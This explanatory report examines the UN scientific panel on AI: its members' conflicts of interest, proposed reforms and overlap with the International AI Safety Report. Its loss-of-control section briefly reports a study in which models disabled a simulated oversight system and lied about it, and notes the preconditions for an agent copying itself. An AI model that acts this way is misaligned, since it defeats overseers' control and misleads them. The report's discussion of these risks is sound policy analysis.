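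Some of the UN bodies that support the Panel also work closely with companies. On 1 July, the day the Panel released its report, Common Dreams relayed an Axios report that the ITU was convening a commission on AI whose members included technology executives. Its co-chairs were Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. The ITU had helped review the Panel's candidates and supplies two of its rapporteurs. Salesforce employs Silvio Savarese, a Panel member. There is no sign that the commission had any part in the Panel's findings, but it is harder to limit companies' access to the Panel when a body that helps staff it also works with them.

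### The members' own work

Researchers can have a stake in a finding even when no money is involved. Someone who has spent ten years warning about a danger, or dismissing it, would like the evidence to prove them right. Tucker and colleagues had this kind of stake in mind when they questioned the July report's emphasis on frontier AI.

Bengio is the clearest example because he holds so many positions. He helps lead LawZero, a non-profit that might attract more support if governments became more worried about unsafe AI. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, from which the Panel took its idea of an evidence dilemma. Sonia Livingstone, the Panel's specialist in children's rights, co-wrote a chapter on generative AI that the Panel cites.

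A rule against citing members' work would be a mistake, since the UN chose them for their expertise and some of the best research is theirs. The usual safeguard is to have other people judge that work. The Panel already has some of this protection, because any member could read and challenge another working group's drafts. It works less well where only one member knows a subject in depth, as may be true of children's rights, so outside reviewers would help most on those subjects.

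Members' institutions may also have contributed to the Panel's work. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, writes that "several members of the Mila community" contributed to the July report. They may only have found references or checked facts, as research assistants do for most professors. But the European Union had asked for safeguards to keep organisations affiliated with members out of the internal deliberations. If Bengio's colleagues may help him, then presumably Barral's colleagues at Google DeepMind may help her. The Panel could allow such help and publish the helpers' names.

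### The rules in force and those of other bodies

The Panel relies on three formal safeguards. Members must keep disclosing their interests, and UN regulations on conduct and accountability apply to them as experts on mission. Each member has also promised to take no instructions about Panel work from any government "or other source", which includes employers and donors.

The promise protects well against direct orders. If a manager at Microsoft told the company's researcher on the Panel to soften a sentence, the researcher would have to refuse. But the promise does little to stop a member from softening the sentence unprompted, so the Panel's independence depends heavily on disclosure and on what happens after it.

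During the negotiations, governments changed the text to require candidates to disclose their interests, which the second revised draft before the UN General Assembly had only encouraged. But that draft covered "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest", and governments dropped those adjectives. This gives candidates more room to decide that a link which only looks bad is not a conflict.

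Other scientific bodies do more to disclose or review their experts' interests, as Tucker and colleagues show. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

If a medicines expert owns shares in a drug company, a journalist can find that out and ask why the expert took part in a decision. A journalist can't do this with an IPCC author, whose declaration is private, but someone other than the author has examined it. The Panel also keeps its declarations private, and it does not appear to have a committee to review them. Ressa told governments that members raise concerns about undue influence among themselves, which means they have to check one another while working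 together to finish a report.

Members are volunteers, and some good candidates might stay away if full publication meant revealing their investments. A member in a country with an authoritarian government could also get into trouble over a declared foreign grant. The Panel could meet most of these concerns by publishing the names of members' employers, funders and the companies in which they hold shares, but not the sums, and by letting a committee see the rest.

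The EU has a stricter rule for its own scientific panel on AI, which the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Under the regulation that governs that panel, its experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Union, 2025). The four UN Panel members who work for American technology companies would fail that test, and Neznamov almost certainly would too.

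The EU's experts, however, can alert the EU's AI Office to a dangerous model, which could lead to action against the company that made it, whereas the UN Panel can only describe evidence. A ban on company employees is easier to justify for a body that helps enforce a law. But the Panel moved closer to that kind of work when it wrote a whole brief about an incident at OpenAI, which strengthened the case for stricter rules.

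### The reforms proposed by the Umeå researchers

Tucker and colleagues published five proposals on 8 July, a week after the report. They addressed the first three to the Panel and the other two to governments and the UN Secretariat. As of early December the Panel does not appear to have adopted any of them in full.

| Proposal | What it would involve | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
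| Publish the methodology | How members weigh evidence, rank subjects, treat minority views and define consensus | No published methodology found |
| Open up the deliberations | Meeting summaries, evidence received, replies to experts' comments | No such records found |
| Show disagreement | Competing views, with the strength of the evidence for each | Partly: the agents brief sets out experts' conflicting views on severe loss of control |
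| Manage interests and funding | Public declarations, amounts and conditions of gifts, a standing committee, rules on stepping aside | Members must disclose, and the July report names donors; no committee or public declarations found |
| Separate the Panel from donors and ODET | Pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat | ODET still coordinates; the drafting staff's reporting line is a partial firewall |

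The critics have interests too. Virginia Dignum sat on the High-Level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, and she leads Umeå's AI Policy Lab, which had sent the UN its own design for the Panel. *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the donors the article discusses. Notes beneath the article disclose Dignum's role on the Advisory Body and the Omidyar grants. The article calls for roughly the same kind of disclosure from Panel members.

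They go too far in writing that neither the report nor the documents on the Panel's organisation address its independence from industry or from states. The July report has a short passage on independence, and the Panel's FAQ rules out UN review of its findings. They are right, though, that these documents contain principles and promises but almost nothing on how to apply them when a member has a conflict of interest.

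The fourth proposal would do the most to address the problems in this section because it combines disclosure with a committee that can act on what members disclose. The committee could decide, for example, that a Microsoft employee may help write about AI in farming but not about OpenAI. Tucker and colleagues assign this reform to governments and the UN Secretariat, but the members could start on it themselves. The resolution does not stop any of them from publishing a declaration, and if a few did so, that would put pressure on the rest to follow.

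For pooled funding, donors would have to agree to pay into a common fund and give up the right to earmark their money for a particular brief or meeting. Some governments may be less willing to give on those terms, since they like to point to what they have paid for. Even without pooling, the UN could publish the amounts and conditions of existing gifts.

Opening up the deliberations is the riskiest of the five. Members who work for a company or a state-owned bank may speak less freely if their employers can read what they said. With a full public record, an employee of Meta who thought the company's models were dangerous might keep quiet, and the Panel would lose the inside knowledge that is the main reason for including company employees. Summaries that report the arguments without names would avoid most of this harm and still show outsiders how the members reached a finding.

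## Whether the Panel duplicates the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report already existed when governments created the Panel in August 2025. Thirty countries had nominated experts to advise on the report, and Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the Panel, chaired it. The UN has arguably appointed 40 volunteers to do a job that about 100 experts were already doing.

In its FAQ, the Panel says that its role is "distinct and complementary" and that it fills a gap "no existing body currently addresses". This is true for farming, languages and children's rights, but much less so for the dangers of the most advanced AI.

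### From Bletchley to the second edition

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, nine days before the UN vote, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio's team also publishes between editions, much as the Panel issues thematic briefs. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

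According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 wrote the report's second edition, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A full draft then went to government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept. Under rules published by the UK government, the chair makes the final decision on substance if the government nominees cannot agree.

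Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is among them, but the United States, which took part in the Bletchley summit, is not. Britain, not the UN, hosts the report, so the American absence is some reason to think Washington's objection to the Panel is not only about the UN. The nominees gave only technical feedback, so their countries have not endorsed the findings.

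### How the two differ

| | Safety Report, 2026 edition | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, with over 100 experts contributing | 40 members |
| Governments' role | Nominees comment on drafts | The Assembly appoints members and hears from the co-chairs |
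| Final decision on the text | The chair, if advisers disagree | The members, by broad consensus |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute | UN bodies, coordinated by ODET |
| Main audience | Policymakers, especially at AI summits | All UN members, especially at the Global Dialogue |
| Latest main report | 220 pages, 1,451 references | 58 pages, 386 references |

The Safety Report has already reduced its potential overlap with the Panel by narrowing its scope. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in the foreword that careful analysis is especially useful there because uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope helps the Safety Report complement the UN Panel.

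The Panel did not narrow its scope in return. In July its members wrote about cyberattacks, biological misuse, jobs and loss of control, each of which has a section in the 2026 Safety Report. They then devoted their first thematic brief to loss of control. The Panel mainly adds coverage of AI's benefits, of subjects such as health care, schools and languages, and of the effects on countries that build little AI. The Safety Report can in turn cover topics that the Panel's military exclusion makes difficult. For example, it discusses cyberattacks by groups associated with states as well as by criminals.

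Membership is the Panel's clearest advantage over the Safety Report. Only three of the 54 African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) nominated an adviser for the 2026 Safety Report, while the Panel has eight African members. Of the 37 countries with a national on the Panel, 17 did not nominate an adviser. Five of these belong to the EU, which nominated one. The other 12 include Ethiopia, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Several of the Safety Report's writers came from American universities, so American researchers took part even though their government did not.

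The Panel is also more permanent than the Safety Report, though the FAQ exaggerates the contrast. The FAQ distinguishes the Panel from "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", but the Safety Report has had two full editions, with updates in between. It does lack a permanent host, however. When the first edition came out, the UK government promised to run the secretariat only until governments agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", and the same body was still helping to run it in 2026. A change in UK policy could therefore threaten the series. The Panel depends on donors for its meetings, but only the General Assembly could abolish it.

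### Loss of control in both reports

In February, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. They said this would require three things: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity.

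Bengio and colleagues cited a laboratory study in which models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements about it. But AI agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which a runaway agent might need to copy itself. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, and added that experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is plausible.

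In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expressed the same worry with much less support. In its main paragraph on the subject, the Panel warns that the risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy and that current oversight cannot manage it. The paragraph contains no definition and cites no research. Elsewhere the Panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped", but it cites a 2015 paper, which cannot show the state of those methods in 2026.

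The members also left out the February finding that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, and did not mention that some experts doubt a catastrophe could happen. Both points would have helped a minister judge the danger. The members may have had good reason to drop the February finding, since Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 and agents had improved since then. But the members did not tell readers that the assessment had changed, or why.

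The September brief corrected much of this. It defines loss of control and reports the experts' disagreement, and its three conditions closely match the factors in the February edition. Bengio's statement that all three had now occurred together in a real system is consistent with his earlier conclusion, because the Safety Report was about cases in which people cannot easily regain control, and people did stop the agents at OpenAI.

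The Panel's July report cites the 2026 Safety Report in about seven places and lists it twice among the references. These are a small share of its citations, but they support some of its most important points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that, without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

### What a second assessment can catch

The two reports also cover much of the same research on employment, where the earlier one is more reliable. In July the Panel treated the contrast between the American and Danish studies it cited as a sign of how institutions shape AI's effects.

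The International AI Safety Report had already cited studies from both countries that found no effect on overall employment. Other studies found declines among workers early in their careers, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained. The main difference in this evidence is therefore between age groups. A labour ministry that read only the Panel's report might look for a Danish policy that had protected workers, but one that read both reports would probably look first at its own school leavers and graduates.

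This kind of checking works best when different people write the two reports, and the Panel is only partly separate. At least five of its 40 members have worked on the Safety Report:

- Bengio has chaired it from the start.
- Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers on the 2026 edition.
- Hoda Heidari was an author of the interim version, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.
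- Balaraman Ravindran is on the author list of the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025).

Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, sat on the Safety Report's first advisory panel, according to Counter Terror Business' *International AI expert panel unveiled*. Mila staff help run the Safety Report, and people from Mila also contributed to the Panel's July report. Most Panel members do not appear to have worked on the Safety Report. Still, a government that finds the evidence dilemma in both reports should not treat them as independent findings.

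### One assessment or several

Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and others argued for complementary reports in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a year before the Panel existed. They wrote that the British-led report had "accomplished a great deal in a short time", but had a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short mandate. They wanted the UN to produce a broad assessment with governments closely involved, while independent scientists continued a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI.

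Each report would make up for a weakness in the other. A small group of specialists can work quickly and go into technical detail. A UN body can win governments' trust more easily, but it has to cover what nearly 200 countries want to know.

The subjects are divided roughly as they proposed, apart from the overlap on advanced AI, but the role of governments is almost the reverse of the proposal. Nominees of 29 governments, including Kenya's, comment on drafts of the British-hosted Safety Report, while governments have no formal chance to comment on the UN Panel's drafts.

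Running two assessments takes more of experts' and readers' time. The Panel's members are volunteers, and many of the experts who could review their work already review the Safety Report. A small ministry has nearly 280 pages to read across the two main reports, plus any updates or briefs. Differences in wording between the reports also let people quote whichever suits them. A company that opposes new rules could have quoted the Safety Report's February finding that AI could not yet escape control, and a campaigner for such rules could have quoted the Panel's July warning, without either mentioning that agents had improved in between.

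A merger would save some of this effort, but governments would lose the check that exposed the problem with the employment evidence. They would also depend on one secretariat and one set of funders. Keeping both and reducing the overlap makes more sense. The Panel could use the latest Safety Report as its starting point on advanced AI, and explain only what has changed and where its members disagree. That would give the Panel more time for subjects the Safety Report does not cover. The timing works, since the last two editions of the Safety Report came out in January and February and the Panel's next report is due in May.

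### Bengio's two chairs

Bengio has supported more than one assessment. When Mila announced in 2023 that he would lead the Safety Report, it said the work should "inform and complement" initiatives at the UN and elsewhere. On 20 February 2026, eight days after he joined the Panel, he spoke about the Safety Report at the AI summit in India. He stressed the need for independent assessments and promised to keep supporting them, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

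His double role lets him see what both teams are working on and help them avoid repeating each other. The decision to narrow the Safety Report suggests that he has tried to do this. He can settle a dispute among the Safety Report's advisers, but on the Panel he shares the chair with Maria Ressa and needs the agreement of other members.

The drawback is that both reports depend on Yoshua Bengio's reputation for impartiality, and he also campaigns on the subject. He has tried to keep these roles apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest", speaking as a researcher and not as the Safety Report's chair. Listeners may have missed that distinction in September, when he warned of "an unprecedented threat" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. A government that sees Bengio as an advocate can dismiss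 both reports on that basis.

Appointing a different chair for one of the reports would remove this shared weakness, but that report would lose the most cited researcher in the field. The change would be easier at the Safety Report. The British government chose Bengio to chair it and, in January 2025, confirmed him only for that year, whereas his colleagues on the Panel elected him as recently as March 2026.
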